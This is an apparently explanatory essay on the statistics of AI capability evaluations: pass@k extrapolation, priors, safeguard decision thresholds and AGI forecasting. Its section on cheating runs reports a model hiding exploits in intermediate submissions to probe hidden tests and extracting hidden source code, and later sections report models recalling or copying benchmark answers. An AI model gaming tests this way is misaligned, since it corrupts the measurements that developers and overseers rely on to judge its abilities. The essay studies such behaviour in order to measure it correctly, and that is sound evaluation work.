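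*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves the general version. With n attempts per task, the counts determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n, however many tasks there are. Those averages determine pass@k for every k up to n, but usually not for larger k. Singh and Singh also calculated the range of pass@1,000 values that would remain possible with unlimited tasks, using the recorded 10,000 attempts per task to estimate the true success rates.

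| Benchmark and model | pass@1,000 from the full record | Possible range with 16 attempts | Possible range with 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 93.3% | 83.2% to 99.9% | 93.2% to 93.4% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 96.9% | 92.5% to almost 100% | 96.8% to 96.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), Llama 3 70B | 99.8% | 99.5% to 99.8% | 99.8% |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 28.7% | 22.5% to 49.7% | 28.7% |

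Sixty-four attempts per task look sufficient here only because the calculation removes the noise from having a limited number of tasks. Estimates from a real evaluation with about 130 tasks would be much more uncertain. With 16 attempts per task, a deliberately cautious 95% interval for the larger model on MATH would typically run from about 72% to almost 100%.

Singh and Singh also fitted a beta distribution to the results expected from 64 attempts. Its predictions of pass@1,000 were 1 to 4 percentage points too low on MATH and CodeContests. On GSM8K, it predicted 99.999% when the reference was 99.8%, a small error in pass@k that makes the expected share of unsolved tasks about 200 times too small. The model had solved one GSM8K task only 13 times in 10,000 attempts and every other task more than 20% of the time, and a single beta distribution can't describe an isolated hard task like that.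 An evaluator could ignore the error when measuring general ability, but not when checking whether any task will remain unsolved after a thousand attempts.

### Allowing for tasks that are never solved

A beta distribution gives no probability to a success rate of exactly zero, so its predicted pass@k always approaches 100% eventually. A zero-inflated distribution adds a share π of tasks that the system can never solve, and uses the beta distribution for the rest. The prediction becomes

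pass@k = (1 − π) · [1 − B(α, β + k)/B(α, β)]

and levels off at 1 − π.

A beta distribution can greatly overestimate pass@k when some problems are impossible. In one of Kazdan and colleagues' simulations, half the problems have a success rate of 30% and half are impossible, so the true pass@1,000 is 50%. A beta distribution with the same mean and variance has a κ of 4.7 and predicts 98%. A zero-inflated distribution can represent both groups. The allocation rule helps the ordinary beta model here because it directs most attempts to problems that have never been solved, and each further failure moves the fitted distribution towards zero.

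In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues compare priors of this kind on the coding benchmarks CodeContests, MBPP and HumanEval. They find that explicit zero inflation is particularly informative when many tasks have success rates near zero. They also propose a measure of whether further attempts are likely to help, but its meaning depends on how well the fitted prior describes the tasks. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) makes zero inflation optional, which is sensible because a benchmark may contain no impossible tasks.

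The estimate of π, the share of impossible tasks, also depends on the distribution chosen for the solvable ones. Suppose an evaluator starts with π = 50% and sees 100 failures in 100 attempts at one task. If success rates on solvable tasks follow the κ = 10 distribution with an average of 0.1, the probability that this task is impossible rises to 92%. If they follow the κ = 1 distribution with the same average, it rises only to 63%, because the model would also fail many solvable tasks 100 times in a row.

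Even after 10,000 attempts, the pass@1,000 estimate for Llama 3 70B on CodeContests still depends on the prior, because the model never solved 87 of the 140 tasks. Treating all 87 as impossible gives the 28.7% in the table, while using the Jeffreys prior for every task gives 32.2%.

Singh and Singh recommend reporting direct estimates for k up to n. For larger k, they recommend reporting the range consistent with the data, along with any model's forecast and its assumptions. An evaluator who can make more attempts can narrow that range by making them at the tasks that have no successes yet. With ten attempts at each task, a forecast of pass@1,000 depends mostly on the assumed distribution of success rates below 10%, so the evaluator should calculate the forecast both with and without zero inflation.

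## Checking the prior before acting on the estimate

Evaluators often estimate a success rate to decide something, such as whether a model needs stricter safeguards before release. The choice of prior can determine that decision. Suppose a developer is worried about any model that can finish The Last Ones more than half the time, and the May checkpoint finished 6 of 10 attempts. Under a uniform prior, the probability that its success rate exceeds one half is 73%. Under Beta(1, 9), the prior with an invented base rate of 0.1 and κ = 10, the probability is 8%.

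### Unequal costs

Whether 8% is low enough to ignore depends on the cost of being wrong. Let q be the probability that p exceeds the threshold, M the cost of missing a dangerous ability, and F the cost of a false alarm. Releasing the model without extra safeguards has an expected cost of qM, and adding them has an expected cost of (1 − q)F. Safeguards are the cheaper choice when

q > F/(F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should add safeguards whenever q is above 10%. The developer would then add safeguards under the uniform prior but not under Beta(1, 9). Under Beta(1, 9), a miss would have to be about 11 times as bad as a false alarm before the developer added them.

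The table shows how this 10% rule would perform over many ten-trial tests.

| Prior | Successes needed to trigger safeguards | False alarms if p = 0.3 | Misses if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3 | 62% | 1% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 7 | 1% | 62% |

Shrinking estimates towards a low base rate would miss the dangerous model in most tests, and using the weak prior would falsely flag the safer model just as often.

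Drug regulators face a similar problem. The US FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) describes rules of the form Pr(d > a) > c, where d is the size of a treatment's effect, a is the smallest worthwhile effect and c is the required probability. One way to choose the rule is to minimise the expected loss from approving drugs that don't work and rejecting drugs that do. The guidance also recommends calculating how a trial would perform under several assumptions about the truth, including pessimistic ones.

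If a developer is worried about missing a dangerous ability, it is better to lower the probability that triggers safeguards than to raise the prior's base rate. A prior chosen for caution would distort every other use of the estimate, such as predicting the next ten attempts, and readers couldn't separate the evidence from the caution. It is also easy to be cautious in the wrong direction. The FDA describes sceptical priors, which treat very large benefits as unlikely and so make a drug harder to approve. In a test for dangerous abilities, the same scepticism about high success rates makes a model easier to release.

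### Reporting an upper bound

When misses do more harm than false alarms, a report should give an upper bound as well as the estimate. After six successes in ten, the one-sided 95% upper bound on p is 80% under the uniform prior and 53% under Beta(1, 9). Acting whenever the bound exceeds the threshold is the same as acting whenever q exceeds 5%, which is appropriate if a miss does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm. This rule leads to safeguards under both priors. Readers with a different threshold can compare it with the same bound.

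METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes in half of its attempts. When METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on earlier models, it estimated the model's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. A judgement of low risk should still hold if the true value is at the top of that range.

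An upper bound does not protect against a strong prior that is wrong. With Beta(5, 45), which has the same base rate but κ = 50, the bound after six successes in ten trials is only 27%.

### The prior predictive check

Before any trials, a prior already implies a probability for every possible count of successes. If the observed count was very improbable, the prior and the data conflict. For Beta(1, 9), the beta-binomial distribution gives the probability of six or more successes in ten as

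(10 · 9 · 8 · 7 · 6 · 5)/(19 · 18 · 17 · 16 · 15 · 14) = 0.8%

The May result therefore contradicts the prior. April's three successes would not have, because three or more had a probability of 12%.

*Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) traces this check to a 1980 paper by Box, who used it to test the prior and the model of the data together. Evans and Moshonov adapted it in 2006 to test the prior alone. Their version adds up the probabilities of all counts that are no more probable than the observed one. Here it gives the same 0.8%, because Beta(1, 9) makes each higher count less probable than the one before.

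Passing the check is weak evidence for a prior. Evans, Guttman and Li (2017), in *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference*, point out that a uniform prior can never fail, since it makes every count equally probable. Ten trials also give the check little power. With a 5% cut-off, Beta(1, 9) fails only if there are five or more successes. A model with a true success rate of 0.3, three times the base rate, would reach five in only 15% of tests.

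Nott, Seah and colleagues (2019), in *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking*, propose a check for a particular kind of fault in the prior. They blend the prior with an alternative and measure how quickly the probability of the observed result rises as the prior moves towards that alternative. For example, moving Beta(1, 9) halfway towards the Jeffreys prior raises the probability of exactly six successes from 0.5% to 1.7%. They compare the rate of increase with those that data generated from the original prior would produce. The choice of alternative determines which faults the check is most sensitive to.

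They also advise checking the model of the data first, because no prior can make up for a flawed data model. For an AI evaluation, this means reading the logs to confirm that the successes were genuine and the attempts independent. A conflict between the prior and the data is worth investigating even when there are enough trials to outweigh the prior, since it may reveal that the evaluator misunderstood the task.

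### Changing a prior after seeing the result

Whether an evaluator may change the prior depends on why the conflict arose. Nott and colleagues give the example of a prior based on an earlier experiment whose data turn out to have been misreported. Correcting the prior is then legitimate, even though the new result prompted the search for the error. Similarly, an evaluator who discovers that older models were tested with a broken tool should correct the base rate.

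If no error turns up, the evaluator can use a weaker prior. Evans and colleagues recommend keeping the prior's most probable value and reducing its strength. Nott and colleagues describe a safer version, in which the analyst lists progressively weaker priors before seeing any data and moves along the list until the conflict disappears. Suppose the list was Beta(1, 9), Beta(1, 5) and Beta(1, 3), which all have a most probable value of zero. The probability of six or more successes in ten is 0.8% under the first, 4% under the second and 12% under the third. With a 5% cut-off, the evaluator would stop at Beta(1, 3), under which the estimate is 50% and p has an even chance of exceeding one half. A mixture prior fixed in advance makes a similar adjustment automatically.

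Without such a plan, an evaluator who sees 6 successes in 10 trials may then decide that 0.6 was a reasonable base rate all along, which counts the same data twice. With κ = 10, that prior raises the probability that p exceeds one half from 73% to 82% without any new trials.

### The sensitivity table and the report

A sensitivity table shows how much the conclusion depends on the prior. This one uses the May result of six successes in ten trials and a base rate of 0.1, and includes the uniform prior for comparison.

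| Prior | Estimate | 95% upper bound | Probability that p exceeds one half | Prior probability of six or more successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 58% | 80% | 73% | 45% |
| κ = 2 | 52% | 74% | 55% | 5% |
| κ = 5 | 43% | 64% | 30% | 2% |
| κ = 10 | 35% | 53% | 8% | 0.8% |
| κ = 50 | 18% | 27% | under 0.001% | 0.07% |

Under the 10% rule, the decision changes at a κ of about 9. This value is worth reporting because it lets readers judge whether the base rate deserves the weight of nine trials. That weight would be hard to justify here, since the result was improbable under every informed prior in the table, and more so as κ increased.

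A report should state s, n, m and κ, the source of the base rate, and the date the evaluator fixed the prior. With the first four, readers can replace the prior with their own. An estimate of 35% could come from 6 successes in 10 trials with a Beta(1, 9) prior, or from 35 in 100 with no prior, and these deserve very different levels of confidence. The source shows whether the base rate came from comparable tests, and the date shows whether the evaluator chose the prior before seeing the result.

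In its draft guidance, the FDA also says drug companies should list the sources they considered but excluded, with reasons, report an assessment of conflict between prior and data, and show the results with different amounts of borrowing from earlier studies. It adds that deciding how to borrow before seeing the earlier studies' results can help, since knowing the results makes it easier to select favourable studies. An AI evaluator could follow this advice by choosing the comparison tasks from their descriptions alone.

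A κ chosen by judgement also needs an explanation. Evans and colleagues ask the analyst for the most probable value of p and a range that almost certainly contains p, then find the beta distribution that puts 99% of its probability in that range. A range of 25% to 75% centred on 50% gives Beta(12, 12), so κ = 24. A colleague who knows the tasks can dispute the range more easily than the number 24.

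### Runs in which the model cheated

All these checks depend on a correct count of successes. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and could not get a reliable time horizon. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard software set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

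| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The interval of 5 to 40 hours does not account for the gap between these two estimates, because it is calculated under a single treatment of cheating.

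Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks without cheating, which may underestimate its ability, while counting them as successes assumes that it could have solved all of them. Leaving them out avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, where it most needed evidence.

A prior can't settle how to count successes that involved cheating. Suppose a model succeeds in six of ten trials but cheated in three of those six. The result is 3 out of 10 if the cheating trials count as failures, 3 out of 7 if they are excluded, and 6 out of 10 if they count as successes. Under a uniform prior, the probability that p exceeds one half is 11%, 36% or 73%, respectively. More trials would make each estimate more precise but wouldn't show which one to use. That depends on what the developer wants to know. A developer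 who wants to know whether the model can write the software should not count the cheating trials as successes, but one who is worried about what the model might achieve by any means may need to.

METR did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that OpenAI's model did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in the company's safety framework. OpenAI supplied those scores and had the right to approve METR's post, although METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

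### Faulty graders and tasks seen in training

Automatic graders can also miscount successes. Suppose a grader rejects a share f of correct solutions and accepts a share g of incorrect ones. With many trials, the observed success rate approaches

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g

If p is 0.6, f is 0.2 and g is 0.05, the observed rate approaches 0.5. Shrinkage doesn't help if the base rate comes from the same grader, and the prior predictive check may show no conflict because both numbers contain the same error. The evaluator can correct the rate only by estimating f and g separately, usually by having people check a sample of solutions.

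OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents such errors in a benchmark of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required code details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name not given in the problem. In another 18.8%, they checked for features missing from the problem description.

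That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them legitimately, a perfect model would score about 84%, close to the best score at the time, 80.9%. But models could sometimes pass them by recalling the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included details from the software's later release notes. OpenAI probed three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks.

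These errors push the score in opposite directions, and the audit does not show which effect is larger. The audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it was well suited to finding correct solutions that the tests rejected. It was much less likely to find tests that accepted incorrect solutions, because problems with such tests would mostly count as solved.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. If the tests on those tasks had rejected every solution, no model could have scored above about 70%, yet the best score had reached 80.3%. Some broken tasks must therefore have counted as successes. Engineers found tests that let incomplete fixes pass in 9.4% of the benchmark, and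 OpenAI's AI-assisted review found them in 4.1%. Another cause, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, is that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings for that reason.

An evaluator should therefore check a sample of both successes and failures before choosing κ. The sample needs to be large enough, because a small audit leaves a lot of uncertainty, just as a small number of trials does. If a reviewer checks ten randomly chosen successes and finds all of them genuine, the 95% upper bound on the share of false successes is still 26%.

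## Forecasting a milestone that has not yet been reached

Forecasters use the same arithmetic to estimate when an AI system will first reach a milestone. They count each year, or each new model, without success as a failed trial. Until a system reaches the milestone, the number of successes, s, is zero, so the forecast depends only on the prior and the number of failures.

### The next trial after n failures

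In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson (2021) applied this approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

Davidson describes a beta prior by two numbers. The first-trial probability, f, is the chance of success on the very first trial, which is the base rate m under another name. The number of virtual successes, v, is the number of imaginary successes in the prior, κm. The prior strength is therefore κ = v/f. After n failures, the posterior mean κm/(κ + n) becomes

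v/(v/f + n) = 1/(1/f + n/v)

This is the chance of success on the next trial. With f = 1/100 and v = 1, it takes 100 failures to halve that chance to 1/200. With v = ½, it takes 50. In this setting, κ is always the number of failures needed to halve the chance.

The number of virtual successes, v, also reflects how sure the forecaster is about the milestone's difficulty. When the prior mean f is small, the prior's standard deviation is about f/√v. With v = 1, the standard deviation is about as large as the mean, so a prior can be vague even when κ is large. For example, with f = 1/300 and v = 1, κ is 300, yet the prior gives a 5% probability to success rates above 1/100 and about 10% to rates below 1/3,000.

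Often the forecaster wants the chance of success within several more trials. With v = 1, multiplying the chances of failure on each of the next t trials cancels most of the terms, and the chance of at least one success is

t/(M + n + t), where M = 1/f − 1

Before any trials (n = 0), this probability equals one half when t = M, so M is the number of trials within which the forecaster originally expected an even chance of success.

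### Why Davidson rejects Laplace's rule for AGI

Laplace's rule of succession, which comes from the uniform prior, has f = ½ and v = 1, so M = 1. Davidson counts 64 years of failure from 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth launched the field of AI, to 2020. The rule then gives a probability of 16/(1 + 64 + 16), or about 20%, for AGI by the end of 2036.

He considers this too high because the rule, applied from 1956, gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. The Jeffreys prior gives 82% within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast, and a forecast that starts much too optimistic is still too optimistic after 64 failures.

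The rule also gives poor results if AGI might be impossible. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% probability that AGI is impossible and a 90% probability that Laplace's rule applies. Under the rule, 64 failures in a row had only a 1 in 65 chance, so they raise the probability of impossibility to 88%. If the forecaster instead uses f = 1/300 and v = 1, the same failures raise it only to 12%, because a long run of failures was likely under that prior. Davidson notes the same problem for values of f much above 1/100.

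To choose f, he looks at four reference classes.

| Reference class | Implied f per year | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
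| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first class he lists 11 scientific and technological advances, which took a median of 75 years. The list includes only successes and leaves out projects that failed or are still going, which he allows for in his cautious estimate. The conjectures have the best data, but he doubts that proving one is much like building AGI. He settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and says others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

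He chooses v by asking how much a run of failures should change the estimate. If f is 1/100, a hundred failures lower the chance to 1/1,100 with v = 0.1 and to 1/110 with v = 10. He thinks the first drop is much too large and the second much too small, and he prefers values between 0.5 and 1. This is a judgement, although the reference classes could in principle supply v as well. If the yearly success rates of similar projects have a standard deviation equal to their mean, v is about 1. It is higher if the rates are closer together.

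The table gives his resulting chances of AGI by 2036.

| Virtual successes v | f = 1/100 | f = 1/300 | f = 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.93% |
| 0.5 | 6.4% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 14% | 5.1% | 1.6% |

Across his preferred range, f changes the forecast by a factor of about six (with v = 1), while v changes it by less than a factor of one and a half. The smaller f is, the less v matters, because 64 failures are unsurprising when the chance each year is 1/1,000. For the same reason, he argues that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against building it soon. With f = 1/300, those failures lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364.

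### The length of a trial

Laplace's rule gives different chances of AGI depending on the length of a trial, and nothing about AGI makes a year the natural length. The chance of AGI within the first ten years of research is 83% with two-year trials, 91% with one-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. These differ because the rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, however long it is.

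Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, illustrate the problem with two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gives a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 48%.

One way to remove the dependence is to make the trials shorter and shorter. Divide the T years without success into N equal trials. The next t years then contain Nt/T trials of the same length, and Laplace's rule gives the chance of success as

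(Nt/T)/(N + 1 + Nt/T)

As N grows, the 1 in the denominator stops mattering, and the chance approaches

t/(T + t)

Both seismologists would say 50%. A milestone that has not been reached in five years has a 1/6 chance of being reached in the next year, whether the forecaster measures time in days or decades.

Sevilla and Erdil also model successes as arriving at a constant rate λ per unit of time. A prior proportional to 1/λ stays the same when the unit changes, but like the Haldane prior it gives no usable answer when there have been no successes. Adding one virtual success gives t/(T + t) again. They warn that the virtual success makes the rule overconfident about early success when there is good reason to expect a long wait, and they advise against using the rule when T is much shorter than t. For example, after one week without success, it gives a 98% chance of success within a year.

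For AGI, the time-invariant rule gives 16/(64 + 16), which is still 20%. The rule removes the dependence on trial length, but its estimate is still too optimistic. Davidson's approach can fix both problems if the forecaster keeps M fixed in years. If M is 299 years, f is 1/300 for yearly trials and 1/3,589 for monthly ones, and both give a 4.2% probability of AGI by 2036. Sevilla and Erdil call his approach a solid choice when reference classes are available, though they would like a more rigorous way to choose v.

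The forecaster still has to decide what counts as a trial. Suppose four models failed at a task over the past year and developers are likely to release eight in the next. The time-invariant rule gives a 50% chance of success next year if the forecaster counts time, and 8/(4 + 8) = 67% if the forecaster counts models. Davidson faces the same choice with AGI. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 is 4% if a trial is a calendar year, 8% if it is a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, and 15% if it is a percentage increase in the computing power used to train the largest systems. The last figure is higher partly because he gives half the weight to a later starting date. He combines these versions, puts a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, and arrives at 8%, with values from 1% to 18% plausible.

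### The first solutions to 68 open problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a benchmark of unsolved problems, offers a more recent test of forecasts made after no successes. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 that he considered especially interesting and difficult. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step of a proof. It gets one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The formal check makes false successes very unlikely, but a model that finds a correct argument can still fail if writing it out in Lean takes too long.

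Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave the first results on 1 September. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

Suppose a forecaster had seen only one model's score of 0 out of 68. Under the uniform prior, the chance that an equally able system solves at least one of 68 similar problems is

68/(1 + 68 + 68) = 49.6%

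The Jeffreys prior has only half a virtual success and gives 29%. A system that scored zero can therefore still have a good chance of success on the next set, even if it has not improved. Pooling all four models' failures would lower the chances to 20% and 11%, but that treats 272 attempts at the same 68 problems as attempts at 272 different problems.

The estimate applies only to other, similar problems that nobody has solved. An equally able system would have a lower chance on the same 68 problems, because it is likely to fail where the first system failed. Bloom left out everything already solved by August 2026, including the three to five problems of this calibre that he estimates AI had solved by then. A forecaster who used the 0 out of 68 to predict success on hard Erdős problems in general would therefore start too low.

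The problems aren't fully independent either. Three of the 68 conjectures propose different answers to the same question, so proving one would disprove the other two. Seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. Bloom says one new insight might settle all seven, though he would be surprised.

### Why GPT-6 Astra's two solutions were not just luck

The benchmark scores alone don't show that Astra is more capable. If one system scores 0 out of 68, an equally able system would solve two or more of 68 similar problems 24% of the time under the uniform prior and 11% of the time under the Jeffreys prior. If two successes fell at random among the 340 attempts by all five models, the same model would get both 20% of the time.

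The stronger evidence comes from extra attempts that Epoch AI made with Astra outside the benchmark run. Astra solved problem 74 in all five extra attempts and problem 126 in all three, while the other four models had each failed both problems. If the model made no difference and successes were randomly assigned to attempts, the probability of Astra getting all five successes on problem 74 would be 1/126, and the probability of it getting all three on problem 126 would be 1/35. The extra attempts often had larger budgets and different agent set-ups, but every solution to these two problems cost less than $300, so the larger budgets don't explain the difference. Astra's lead on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index also suggests that it is the stronger model. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol is four points behind.

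Chance still affected how many problems Astra solved. It solved problem 1 in two of four attempts, and problems 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each. It failed all 172 of its attempts on 56 of the other problems. A single success rate of 3% doesn't describe this pattern, since Astra nearly always solves a couple of the problems and hardly ever solves most of the rest. The variance formula for the spread across tasks gives a κ of roughly one half. A different list of 68 problems could easily have included none that Astra can solve, or several more than this list did.

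The budget also determines what counts as a success. Because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, Epoch AI measured its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which were about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and removed a solution to problem 1 that had cost $405. The score would have been three without this correction and five with all the extra attempts included, at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. A forecast of "the first solution" therefore needs to specify the budget and the number of attempts, or people could disagree about whether it has happened.

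According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a set of results that OpenAI published that month. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that an unreleased model produced those results after trying about 4,000 problems. If we update a uniform prior on Astra's 2 out of 68, the chance that an equally able system would solve 17 or more of 68 similar problems is below one in a thousand. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the 17 include solutions by anyone at any cost. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, also considers it unverified that a single agent solved such problems in one attempt until others can replicate the results. But even if many of the 17 took more than one attempt,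 a forecast that assumed Astra's success rate would continue was badly out of date within two months.

### When the success rate is not constant

A beta prior treats p as unknown but fixed, whereas AI developers are trying to raise it. The estimate 1/(1/f + n/v) falls with every failure, whatever values the forecaster chooses for f and v, so it cannot represent a belief that the next model has a better chance than the last one.

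Davidson agrees that a constant chance is unrealistic. His main reply is that the prior on p is only a means of producing a probability for each possible date, so if those probabilities are reasonable, it doesn't matter that the process behind them is wrong. He argues that his choices of f and the other inputs affect the forecast much more than the assumption of a constant chance does.

To check his method, Davidson compared it with models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In those models, the chance of success starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. He set both kinds of model to give the same chance of AGI within 100 years. After a few decades, their estimates of the chance of AGI in the next year agreed to within a factor of two, because the step-by-step models didn't fix the number of steps remaining. He doesn't consider this conclusive because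 he tried only a few such models.

His other reply is to count research effort or computing power instead of years. When those inputs grow faster, more trials occur each year, so the yearly chance can rise even though the chance per trial falls. How trials are counted also matters when choosing a starting date. With f = 1/300, counting every year since 5000 BC as a failure lowers the forecast from 4.2% to 0.22%, but weighting each year by its technological progress raises it to 3.1%.

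These replies work best when the forecaster knows very little about how close the milestone is. Davidson deliberately assumes this, but he lists leaving out evidence of progress as a weakness of his method. If nobody had built AGI by the end of 2026, the calendar-year version would lower the yearly chance from 1/364 to 1/370, whatever AI systems had learned to do in those six years. Ignoring progress is much harder to justify for benchmarks. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026) reports that Anthropic's best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath rose from below 10% with Opus 4.5, its model early in the year, to 88% with Fable 5. Even allowing for the corrections to the benchmark, no fixed success rate fits both scores.

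### Extrapolating a trend to the threshold

The alternative is to measure a capability that improves steadily and estimate when it will reach the level the milestone requires. If the best system scores x today, scores rise by g a year, and the milestone requires a score of c, the predicted wait is (c − x)/g years.

Since nobody knows c exactly, the forecaster needs a probability distribution for it. Suppose it is a normal distribution with mean c and standard deviation σ, and write Φ for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. The probability that the threshold is below the score expected in t years is

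F(t) = Φ((x + gt − c)/σ)

Since the milestone hasn't happened yet, the threshold must be above today's score. The chance of reaching it within t years is therefore

[F(t) − F(0)]/[1 − F(0)]

The table compares the trend forecast with Laplace's rule. For the trend, the best score is 162 and rises by 16 points a year, and the threshold is 170 with a standard deviation of 8. These numbers are invented for illustration. For Laplace's rule, four models have already failed and one new model appears each quarter.

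| Chance of a first success | Laplace's rule | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| In the first quarter | 17% | 18% |
| In the second, if not before | 14% | 28% |
| In the third, if not before | 13% | 38% |
| In the fourth, if not before | 11% | 49% |
| Within the year | 44% | 81% |

The two forecasts start almost equal, but each failure lowers the probability of success under Laplace's rule and raises it under the trend. Under the trend, a failure mostly means that the threshold is a little above the current score, and the next model will score higher.

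A trend forecast depends on its estimate of the growth rate, which can change abruptly. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 126.2 on its Capabilities Index in March 2023 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 132.7 in September 2024. A straight line through those scores rises about 4 points a year and reaches GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 in 2032. Starting the line from Claude 3 Opus (126.5 in February 2024) instead gives about 11 points a year and a date in late 2027. Astra reached 166 in September 2026. Epoch AI classes the three earlier models as non-reasoning, so a line through their scores could not account for the later shift to models that reason at length before answering. The scores were also noisy, and GPT-4's interval (120.8 to 130.1) overlapped Gemini's (128.5 to 133.8).

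The threshold can be even harder to estimate than the growth rate. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on FrontierMath's hardest tier but solved none of the 68 Erdős problems, so a forecaster who expected the first solution when a model reached 80% on that tier would have been wrong. In hindsight, the threshold for that benchmark run appears to lie between Fable 5.1's score of 164 on the Capabilities Index and Astra's 166, but a two-point gap is too small to support a reliable rule. If index scores rise 16 points a year, a 10-point error in the threshold moves the predicted date by more than seven months.

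A forecaster who is unsure whether the trend will continue can give some weight to each method, much as Davidson weights his trial definitions. With equal weights, the forecast for the year in the table is 63%. If the year passes without a success, the forecaster can update the weights using Bayes' rule. Failure had a 56% chance under Laplace's rule and a 19% chance under the trend, so the weight on Laplace's rule rises from 50% to 75%. The forecaster should record both forecasts in advance, along with the budget and number of attempts allowed, to score each one once the outcome is known.

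## Scoring milestone forecasts and what resolved forecasts show

A scoring rule gives a probability forecast a numerical score based on what happened. In the invented example from the last section, Laplace's rule gave a 44% chance of a first success within the year, and the trend gave 81%. The trend forecast will score better than Laplace's rule if the success comes and worse if it doesn't. A forecaster can average these scores over many questions to compare the two methods.

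### Two scores for yes-or-no questions

The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability q and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

(q − y)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst forecast scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. This is the log-loss that Reznik used to choose a discount for old trials, and lower is again better.

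| Forecast | Brier, success | Brier, no success | Log score, success | Log score, no success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, 44% | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Trend, 81% | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 1.66 |

Both rules reward honest forecasts. If the event's true chance is r, the expected Brier score is

(q − r)² + r(1 − r)

which is lowest when q = r. The second term is due to luck, and no forecaster can avoid it. The plain gap |q − y| doesn't reward honesty. With a true chance of 60%, the forecaster would get the best expected score by saying 100%.

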